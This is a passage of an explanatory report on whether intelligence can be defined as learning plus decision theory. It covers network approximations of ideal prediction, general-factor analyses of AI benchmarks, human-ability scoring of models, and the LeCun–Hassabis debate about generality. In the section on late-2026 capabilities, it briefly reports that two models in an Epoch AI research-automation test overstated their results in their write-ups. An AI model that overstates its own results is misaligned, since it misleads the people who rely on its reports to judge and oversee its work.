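The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is mostly about deciding, because it changes which outputs the model chooses. Many systems also compute more when answering, for example by writing out a chain of reasoning or comparing several attempts. The extra computation is like planning when the model weighs possible actions, but it can also improve a prediction, so it fits partly under both halves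 of the definition.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues treat pretraining as an approximation of AIXI's predictor and say that following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning. They consider it an open question how much of that planning already comes from reinforcement learning or from the software that turns models into agents.

A model trained only to predict can make mistakes when it starts to act. Suppose it is trained on thousands of records in which an expert who knows where a prize is opens one of two boxes and finds it. In those records, the opened box always contains the prize. A model that acts by continuing the record will open either box, confidently predict that the prize is inside, and be wrong half the time. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of mistake a causal delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, although only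 the expert's choices carried that information. Training in which the model acts and observes the consequences can correct the error.

Genewein and colleagues review two systems that learned in different ways. Gato, an early DeepMind model, learned more than 600 tasks, including playing video games and controlling a robot, by imitating recorded behaviour. It did worse than specialised systems and could not outperform the experts it copied. AdA, another DeepMind agent, trained by acting in a vast range of simulated 3D tasks. It could adapt to a new task within a few attempts, about as fast as people do.

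### Training a network to predict anything

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks towards Solomonoff induction itself. They first generated sequences of 256 bits from random context trees, for which the best possible predictor is known to be context tree weighting, the method in MC-AIXI's learner. Although nobody had programmed the networks to use this method, large transformers matched it almost exactly, as did large LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

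Grau-Moya and colleagues then trained networks on the outputs of random computer programs, written in a variant of the small language that Legg and Veness had used to generate environments. Each program could run for at most 1,000 steps. Larger networks made better predictions, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as Solomonoff's theory would suggest. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions, so they used the programs that had produced the sequences to work out an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. Every network's loss was below this limit, even though the networks never saw the programs, but the limit was loose.

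Transformers trained only on random programs also did somewhat better than guessing on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. This is encouraging but modest evidence of general learning. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

A good predictor can compress data by giving likely items short codes. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on text, compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG. It compressed speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Much smaller text-trained transformers made the images larger. Genewein and colleagues point out that Chinchilla would be impractical for compressing a gigabyte of data, because the model itself takes up about 140 gigabytes. But its results suggest that learning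 to predict text can produce some ability to find patterns in other kinds of data.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the important structure comes from the choice of training data. In the experiment with random programs, for example, researchers filled the training data with programs' outputs and then fitted the network to it by ordinary optimisation. This is correct, and Genewein and colleagues also say that the training data define the hypotheses a network considers. But every learner needs a prior, and even Solomonoff's prior depends on someone's choice of programming language. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call these networks universal, but a weaker reason to deny that they learn.

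### When a planner relies on an imperfect predictor

A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor, and its error can be small on average but large in a particular environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proved how large these errors can be. If a network's average loss is η bits higher than the ideal predictor's, its additional prediction error is at most about η when averaged over environments in the same proportions as in training. But in a single environment that had probability w in training, the additional error can be about η/w.

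Suppose the opening of a sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the training data. If the network guessed the next 10,000 bits at random, its average loss would rise by no more than 0.01 bits. A test that samples the usual data would almost never reveal the problem, but the predictions would be worthless to someone who needed them. Li and Teng suggest adding training data for tasks that are rare but important.

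Planning can make this worse, because an agent's own choices determine which predictions it relies on. A hospital's records might contain no children who had treatment B. Training then puts no limits on what a model predicts for children given B, and if it happens to predict good outcomes, a planner will recommend B for children. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) explains that a planner tends to choose the actions about which its model is too optimistic.

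Suwandi also gives an upper limit on the error in a plan's predicted value. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.01, the limit is about 0.06 for an agent that acts as people did in the training data. It rises to 0.59 for an agent that follows some course of action 100 times as often as they did, so the predictions may be almost no help. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that any particular language model meets the theorem's assumptions. But they explain how combining a good predictor with a good planner can produce a poor agent.

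### Exploration, updating and preferences in language models

Researchers have also given language models simple problems with known best strategies. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on versions of the doctor's problem. In a hard version, the model had 100 turns to choose among five options, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The models often settled on an option early and never went back to the best one. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and gave it a summary of each option's results so far. The models therefore needed help keeping track of evidence as well as choosing.

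In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues tested how Google's Gemma 2 models make choices. They asked a model to apply a standard formula that weighs both an option's average reward and how little is known about it. The model's written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When the reasoning was correct, the model still picked the option with the best results so far in 58% of cases and the one the formula recommended in only 21%. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning made it explore more, but still too little.

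Genewein and colleagues describe similar failures in more complicated settings. In a test called LMAct, models saw up to a million tokens of expert play in six tasks, including chess, crosswords and noughts and crosses. They could explain the best strategy for noughts and crosses but did not follow it when they played. More examples often did not help and sometimes made their play worse. In BALROG, a set of six games, even the best models made only modest progress, and adding images often reduced their scores.

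The failures count against the idea that enough knowledge automatically produces good decisions. They are less useful as a guide to what AI can do now, because the simple choice tests were run on models that are several generations old. Genewein and colleagues still considered models brittle at interactive tasks in early 2026. But the later text of *From AGI to ASI* mentions AI moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, which requires a very long series of connected decisions.

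Tests of updating measure whether a model revises its predictions as Bayes' rule requires. Among other things, the predictions shouldn't drift in a direction the model could have foreseen. The doctor's estimate for treatment B meets this requirement, because it starts at 1/2 and is equally likely to move to 2/3 or 1/3. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested language models against this requirement and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that their theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only from a perfectly trained network. This is a fair defence, but it makes the theory harder to test on real models.

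Linlu Qiu and colleagues ran a more practical test in which a model recommends flights to a simulated customer over five rounds and must infer the customer's preferences from earlier choices. Most models improved very little after the first round. Qiu and colleagues then trained models to imitate the guesses of an exact Bayesian assistant, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them on the right answers, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. Models can apparently learn to update their guesses well even if ordinary training hasn't taught them to.

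A decision maker also needs reasonably consistent preferences. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The fit was better for larger models, which less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

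Critics doubt that the answers reveal stable values. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in the same year that models' stated preferences could change considerably with the format of a question. Forcing a model to choose between two options can also make it appear to have a preference when it would otherwise have said it had none. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models answer more consistently is still interesting, because random answers wouldn't become more consistent with size. But the models were describing hypothetical choices, and they may not act on the preferences they state, just as a model can explain the best move in noughts and crosses and then play a different one.

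### What happens inside the network

All these tests measure behaviour, which many internal processes could produce. A network that makes the doctor's predictions might count cures and failures, or might have learned a shortcut that gives the same answers. Researchers have to look at the network's internal activity to find out which it does.

In a few cases, networks trained on sequences seem to have learned part of the structure behind the data. Genewein and colleagues report that Vladimir Mikulik and others trained LSTMs on sequences of coin tosses and could match the networks' internal states to those of an exact Bayesian predictor. The predictor's states depend on the numbers of heads and tails. Another network, trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. Both tasks are much simpler than ordinary language.

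Chess networks complicate the distinction between searching and not searching. Erik Jenner and colleagues found that some middle layers of a Leela network represented positions that would arise later in the game. The network may therefore look ahead internally even when no separate program runs a search. Researchers have not yet analysed the Stockfish-trained transformer in the same detail, and Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear how much the transformer searches internally.

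Changing the test conditions can also rule out some explanations without examining the network's internals. The transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained matched context tree weighting on sequences of 256 bits but failed badly on sequences of 1,024 bits, where the LSTMs did better. Context tree weighting works equally well at any length, so the transformers must have been using a different procedure.

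## Test scores and observed breadth in people and AI models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman gave "general intelligence" a statistical meaning. He noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, and he attributed this to a single underlying quantity, the general factor, or g. If AI models' scores are correlated across tests in the same way, the word "general" may describe a pattern in the data, even if nobody agrees on a definition of intelligence.

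### How to extract a general factor

Suppose many people take three tests. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and shape puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and shape puzzles at 0.42. A single factor can account for all three correlations. Each test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and multiplying two tests' loadings should give the correlation between those tests. The loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for shape puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor explains, which averages about 50% across the three tests. Ten tests would have 45 correlations and only ten loadings to match them, so a single factor could easily fail to fit.

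Many studies of AI models use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, this first component captures

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance, or 55% for ten tests that correlate at 0.5. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of saying that the correlations are high on average.

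*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component usually captures 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. Estimates of g from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. So psychologists have found a stable pattern, but they disagree about what causes it. Krakauer distinguishes this pattern from the claim that one mental capacity produces it.

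The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern doesn't require a single capacity. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then have about half their abilities in common and correlate at about 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would account for 55% of the variance, well within the human range, although hardly any ability would contribute to all ten.

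The factor also describes differences across a population, not a mechanism inside one person. Larger towns tend to have more dentists and more cinemas, so data on towns would yield a "size" factor, but that factor wouldn't explain how a dentist works. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no general factor, because there would be no differences to correlate, however broad those abilities were. Legg and Hutter's definition concerns how widely a single agent can succeed, which g doesn't measure.

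### Intelligence tests and decision errors

Human test scores are more useful for checking the decision-theory half of the definition. If intelligence includes choosing by expected value, people with higher intelligence scores should make fewer choices that violate decision theory. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have spent many years studying whether they do.

One such error is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so no set of utilities can justify both choices. Together they violate independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

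In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West reported seven studies in which many well-known errors were unrelated to cognitive ability. These included the certainty effect, continuing with a bad plan because of money already spent, and letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. In a further experiment, however, higher ability did protect people from some errors, including probability matching. If a light is green 70% of the time, always guessing green is right 70% of the time. Many people learn this frequency well but guess green on only 70% of trials, so they are right only 58% of the time.

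Toplak, West and Stanovich tested about 350 people in 2011 on a wide range of such problems. They also gave them a three-question test of whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious. Scores on this short test predicted performance on the problems better than measures of cognitive ability did. They later developed a much longer test of rational thinking, which they describe in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Among more than 700 people, total scores on the longer test correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7.

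The low correlations for single problems may be consistent with the high one for the long test. One answer is a very noisy measure of how someone makes decisions, and noise lowers correlations. The early studies also relied on university students, who differ less in ability than the whole population does, and this narrower range lowers correlations too. The figure of 0.7 is probably the better guide. It means the two scores share about half their variance.

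The rest can be read in two ways. Intelligence tests may omit part of intelligence, since they set well-defined problems with correct answers and rarely require anyone to weigh risks or notice a tempting mistake. Or the tests may measure intelligence adequately, and the learning-plus-decision definition adds rationality. Stanovich prefers to keep the words "intelligence" and "rationality" separate, which fits the history, because the definition closely resembles the economist's account of a rational agent. The correlations don't distinguish between these readings, because both predict the same scores. But they do show that a definition that includes good decisions will rank some people differently from an IQ test.

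### A general factor among AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) in place of mental tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the first such study, in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models in 2023. They found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models the next year and found one dominant factor. Later studies, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026), agree more with Ilić and Gignac's result.

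| Study | Models | Tests | Explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of the variance the tests have in common |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% of the variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

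The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu notes that one study of 60 models found eight factors. Zhu himself used parallel analysis, a fairly strict rule that keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would usually produce. He found only one factor in his data, which came from a public leaderboard in July 2026.

A single number doesn't capture all the differences between models' scores. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from scores on the other eleven benchmarks. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%, a small improvement that disappeared under some prediction methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of capability and finds that the scale predicts most scores well. It also mentions an analysis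 with a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, for strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

Krakauer asks whether the general factor has weakened as developers specialise. His data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. The five main tests cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

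| Models | Number of models | Tests | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The figure of 64% should count for very little. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so even random scores would give a first component of well over a third. The fall from 92% to 77% is more interesting, but it is based on only seven models in each period, and no second factor passed parallel analysis in either. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialised training and new designs, but higher scores may also have contributed. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance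 errors account for more of the remaining variation, which lowers correlations even if no developer specialises.

After subtracting the general component, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations between tests are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as further evidence of specialisation and concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but most of the pattern follows from the arithmetic. All five tests contribute almost equally to the component, so subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. When one remainder is high, the others have to be low on average. If five equally variable remainders add up to exactly zero, their average correlation must be −0.25. The negative average therefore doesn't show a trade-off, though the groupings may still mean something, such as the link between competition mathematics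 and graduate science.

### How shared training data could produce the factor

Test scores could show a strong general factor across models even if the models had no general ability. Suppose three tests cover law, medicine and chemistry, and knowing one subject doesn't help with the others. Developers all train on the same mixture of internet text, but some use ten times as much as others. Models trained on more text will know more about all three subjects, so the three scores will correlate strongly across models, and the general factor will reflect how much text each developer used.

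Krakauer raises this possibility and adds two others. Newer models tend to be better at everything because developers design them to be, and developers also train with well-known benchmarks in mind. Time alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of his five tests. After removing that trend, the first component still explains 77% of the remaining variance, so the difference between old and new models doesn't fully explain the factor.

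Zhu similarly corrected for release date, which explains about half of the variation in his general factor. This lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. He also reports that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* corrected for model size instead, which reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

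These corrections can't rule out the explanation from training data, however many models a leaderboard lists, because two models of the same size and date can still differ in how much good text went into them. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, give one of them extra chemistry text, and see whether it scores higher on law. If it did, it would have learned something that applies to both subjects.

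According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac concluded from their factor that the scores justified talk of general achievement but not of general intelligence. This is close to Chollet's point that skill can come from training data as well as from an ability to learn.

Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model has. If all models score zero on tests of some ability, those scores don't vary, so they contribute nothing to any factor. To find such gaps, researchers have to compare models with an outside standard, such as what people can do.

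### Scoring models on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard. They take their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of factor analyses. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of a system's score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
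|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for long-term memory storage matter most for the learning half of the definition. This category covers retaining new information from experience, such as a person's name or a procedure corrected the day before. Both models could use information within one conversation but kept almost nothing afterwards. The scheme covers decisions less explicitly. Planning is one of five skills within on-the-spot reasoning, which is one of the ten abilities, so a system could score well over 90% even if it couldn't plan. *Definitional alignment before capability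 alignment* (2026) praises the scheme for its precise human standard but notes that it leaves out acting autonomously and doesn't state whether answering prompts is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that weighting abilities equally is one choice among many and that the total score can mislead. If GPT-5's three best abilities counted for half of the total, its score would be 68%. They also say that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it couldn't store long-term memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile of ability scores.

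*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric means to penalise uneven scores. The geometric mean of five scores is the fifth root of their product, so a single low score reduces it sharply. GPT-4 has full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80, but its geometric mean in that paper is 6.3. Strictly, the geometric mean should be zero, and a result of 6.3 implies replacing the zero with 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would have given about 40. The method makes the gap visible, but its results depend heavily on the arbitrary value used in place of zero.

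In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table therefore shows where models stood in 2025 and is a poor guide to what they can do now. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Laura Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would probably close most of the gaps but that continual learning needed a breakthrough.

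### What models could do in late 2026

Tests with long or unfamiliar tasks show how far models have advanced since then. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the independent evaluator METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR has since reported that the abilities models need for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Its time-horizon tasks mostly involve software, so a longer horizon is evidence of longer chains of good decisions in one broad field, not in every field.

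The most striking results are in mathematics, where a model can't simply copy a new proof from its training data. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). OpenAI says that an unreleased model generated the proof and that its public model GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a reported formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

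ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, comes closer to testing intelligence defined as machine learning plus decision theory. A model must explore an unfamiliar environment without instructions, infer the goal, learn how the environment works and plan its actions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Since the same model got both scores, a low score may reflect what the surrounding software lets a model remember rather than how well it can learn.

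Models have found it harder to discover a method that nobody has specified. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. The test covered only one problem, and the proofs show that models can do original work. Choosing informative experiments may be harder than searching for a proof that a computer can check.

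Models still fail at some things most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they were consistently right across variants and repeated tries in only 85.8% of groups. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

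Physical tasks are another gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that robots struggle in unstructured environments, though driverless cars are in wide use.

### What uneven performance says about generality

Some of this unevenness comes from how researchers choose and score tests. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so their results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Requiring repeated success also magnifies small error rates. A model that is right 97% of the time will answer four independent questions correctly only 89% of the time. But this stricter score is the relevant one for someone who needs a task done correctly every time.

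Several failures can also have one cause. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with shapes. When the same problems were described in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. Apparently they could reason about the patterns but could not see them well. In that case, a poor score on a reasoning test is weak evidence of poor reasoning, as it would be for a person tested without their glasses.

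Unevenness does show that one cannot judge a model's breadth from its best results, though one often can with people. Anyone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly count mugs, because people learn to count first and the same person's abilities tend to go together. Models don't acquire abilities in that order. The general factor in their scores doesn't change this, because it comes from comparing models with one another. Each new model could be better than the last at both mathematics and vision and still be far better at mathematics than at vision.

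Dhar and colleagues propose a measure that takes such patterns into account. They arrange tasks by difficulty and call a model more general if its successes are less spread out, so that it solves the easy tasks and fails the ones above some level. This would distinguish a model that fails only the hardest tasks from one with the same average that fails only trivial ones. However, their formula also rewards a low ceiling. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above it counts as nearly three times as general as one that does the same up to difficulty 10. Anyone using the measure would therefore have to report the ceiling too. They would also have to decide whose ranking of difficulty to use, since current models don't find tasks hard in the same order as people do.

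Crediting the achievements of different systems to "AI" can make any one of them look broader than it is. AGI Society points out that the model that generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof was not the one people claimed was generally intelligent. Driverless cars depend on yet other systems. A collection of specialised machines could cover every task on a list without any of them being general, so evidence of breadth has to come from one system doing all the tasks with the same tools.

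## Arguments over whether the definition supports talk of AGI

The learning-plus-decision definition seems to lead to AGI in five steps:

1. Intelligence is learning combined with decision theory.
2. Neither part belongs to any particular subject.
3. So intelligence can be general.
4. So a machine could have general intelligence at or above the human level.
5. So "AGI" names a definite thing.

Step 2 is right that Bayes' rule and expected utility work the same way for cures as for chess moves. But arithmetic also applies to any subject, and a pocket calculator is not a general intelligence. Having rules that apply to any subject removes only one obstacle to generality. How far a system gets also depends on its hypotheses, data and computing time, and on who supplies the list of possibilities that decision theory takes as given.

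The word "general" also changes meaning between steps. In step 3, a method is general if nothing in it restricts it to one subject. In step 4, a machine is general if it handles many subjects despite limited memory and time. In step 5, "general" usually also requires some human level of performance. An argument for one kind of generality can easily look like an argument for the others.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

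In December 2025, on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, accepted something very close to step 1 but denied step 3. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he described intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. He also said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view the phrase is just a name for human intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to the people who have it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in which he called "AGI" a misnomer and preferred "advanced machine intelligence", meaning systems that learn world models and plan actions to fulfil an objective.

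LeCun's main example was chess. People play it badly compared with machines, because searching through possible moves takes more speed and memory than a brain has.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it is learning, but argued that a general system can, in principle, learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Brains and large AI models are general in this sense, he said, because they are approximately Turing machines. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying it was amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

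The argument from Turing machines proves less than it seems to. A cheap laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory. A person with a pencil could run a chess engine's program by hand, but at one step a minute, a billion steps would take about 1,900 years. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous blog post about a different paper, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that a universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the original does, and that the intelligence may belong to the program.

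Learning a program from data is also harder than running it. Lattimore and Hutter's environment defeats a computable agent by rewarding whatever the agent doesn't do, and a program can defeat any predictor with a fixed rule in the same way, by outputting the opposite of each guess. So no such predictor can learn everything computable from data alone, although a person given the program could follow it. Hassabis's claim is more plausible as a claim about what people could do with full instructions and unlimited time than as one about what they could discover.

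His other argument is better. Humans build aircraft even though their ancestors didn't need them to survive, so human brains must be able to do things well outside the tasks that shaped them. LeCun could answer that people invented chess to suit human minds, and that a game nobody could follow would never have caught on. That reply works for chess but not for the 747, because engineers can't choose the laws of aerodynamics. The 747 is evidence that a finite system can have broad abilities, which matters more in practice than what a brain could do with endless time.

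The two men disagree less about machines than their tone suggests. LeCun thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI and that people who expect AGI within a year or two are deluded. A definition of intelligence can't settle that dispute, which is about methods and dates.

### How broad a finite system can be

LeCun and three co-authors soon developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention leave people able to handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Bats, for example, can echolocate and most people can't. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good only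 by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

The sliver is indeed tiny. There are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) problems that take 100 yes-or-no facts as input and have a yes-or-no answer. For most of them, the shortest description is roughly as long as a full list of answers, which would take about 10³⁰ bits, more than any brain or computer could store. But nearly all these problems are patternless lists that nobody would want to solve. Counting them all equally repeats the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite, and hardly anyone believes that this assumption holds in the real world.

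Their argument about energy has the same weakness. They say that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each one. This is true if every task gets an equal share. If the first task gets half the energy, the second a quarter and so on, the first ten get 99.9% of it and every later task still gets something. Effort spent on one task can also help with others, as learning to read helps with both law and medicine.

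Goldfeder and colleagues' practical evidence is more convincing. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on a single problem. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them if the tasks compete for the network's capacity. Planning can take an impossible amount of computation in the worst case, but an agent that handles only certain kinds of environment can avoid many such cases. They conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be handled by separate AI systems.

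They allow one exception, for a system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself. This is a large concession, because a single AI system that can work out which of its parts a new task needs isn't made narrow by its internal specialisation. Similarly, a hospital can treat more illnesses than a surgeon because it employs many specialists, and patients still deal with one hospital. GPT-6 Astra checked a research-level proof and also solved unfamiliar puzzle games, which is at least some evidence that one model can cover very different work.

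How much specialisation helps also depends on how varied the work is. Suppose a specialist scores 1.0 at its own task and 0.1 at everything else, while a generalist scores 0.8 at everything. The specialist does better on average only if its own task makes up more than about 78% of the work. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but that AIXI wins once the set is broad enough. That result assumes unlimited computing, so it doesn't help buyers choose between real products. Goldfeder and colleagues' advice is probably right for someone who knows the task in advance, as protein researchers do.

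### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that existing definitions of AGI are bad. They think a definition of the field's goal should pass three tests. It must be feasible, meaning that a system could in theory meet it. It must be consistent, so if it claims to be general, it must cover more than a chosen subset of tasks. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

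They apply these tests to well-known definitions, including one by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed levels of AGI in 2024.

| Definition | Test it fails | Reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Consistency | Human cognition isn't general |
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task that people can do | Consistency | Leaves out physical tasks and those people can't do |
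| Chollet: efficiency of acquiring skills | Consistency | Chollet admits that people are general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks, at or above human level | Feasibility | Finite resources can't support so much direct performance |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Feasibility | The environments include everything computable |
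| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Assessability | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

The arguments that definitions of AGI are inconsistent depend on reading "general" as "covering everything", which isn't how people normally use the word. A general hospital treats only humans, for example, and its name isn't contradictory. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that wording matters when it defines the goal of a whole field, because a goal modelled on people may be too narrow. That is a fair reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't make the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, and their definition gives any system a fairly definite score.

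The claims of infeasibility are harder to defend. Legg and Hutter's measure is a score, and an agent can score respectably by doing well only in the simplest environments. Morris and colleagues require a wide range of tasks, which is far fewer than all tasks, and people already perform a wide range with finite brains. The complaint about OpenAI's definition is the fairest of the three, though a tester could sample jobs without checking every one.

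Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how fast an agent acquires new skills. This measure fits the learning half of the definition well, and it avoids a fault of fixed task lists, which is that developers can train for them. They also suggest building such systems with world models, which support planning.

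But SAI has trouble meeting Goldfeder and colleagues' own tests. Its first clause covers everything people can do, so it still uses people as the benchmark, and the list of those tasks is long and growing. Its second clause depends on which tasks are useful, but they say they leave defining usefulness to others. Without a definition, two testers could choose different tasks and rank the same systems in opposite orders.

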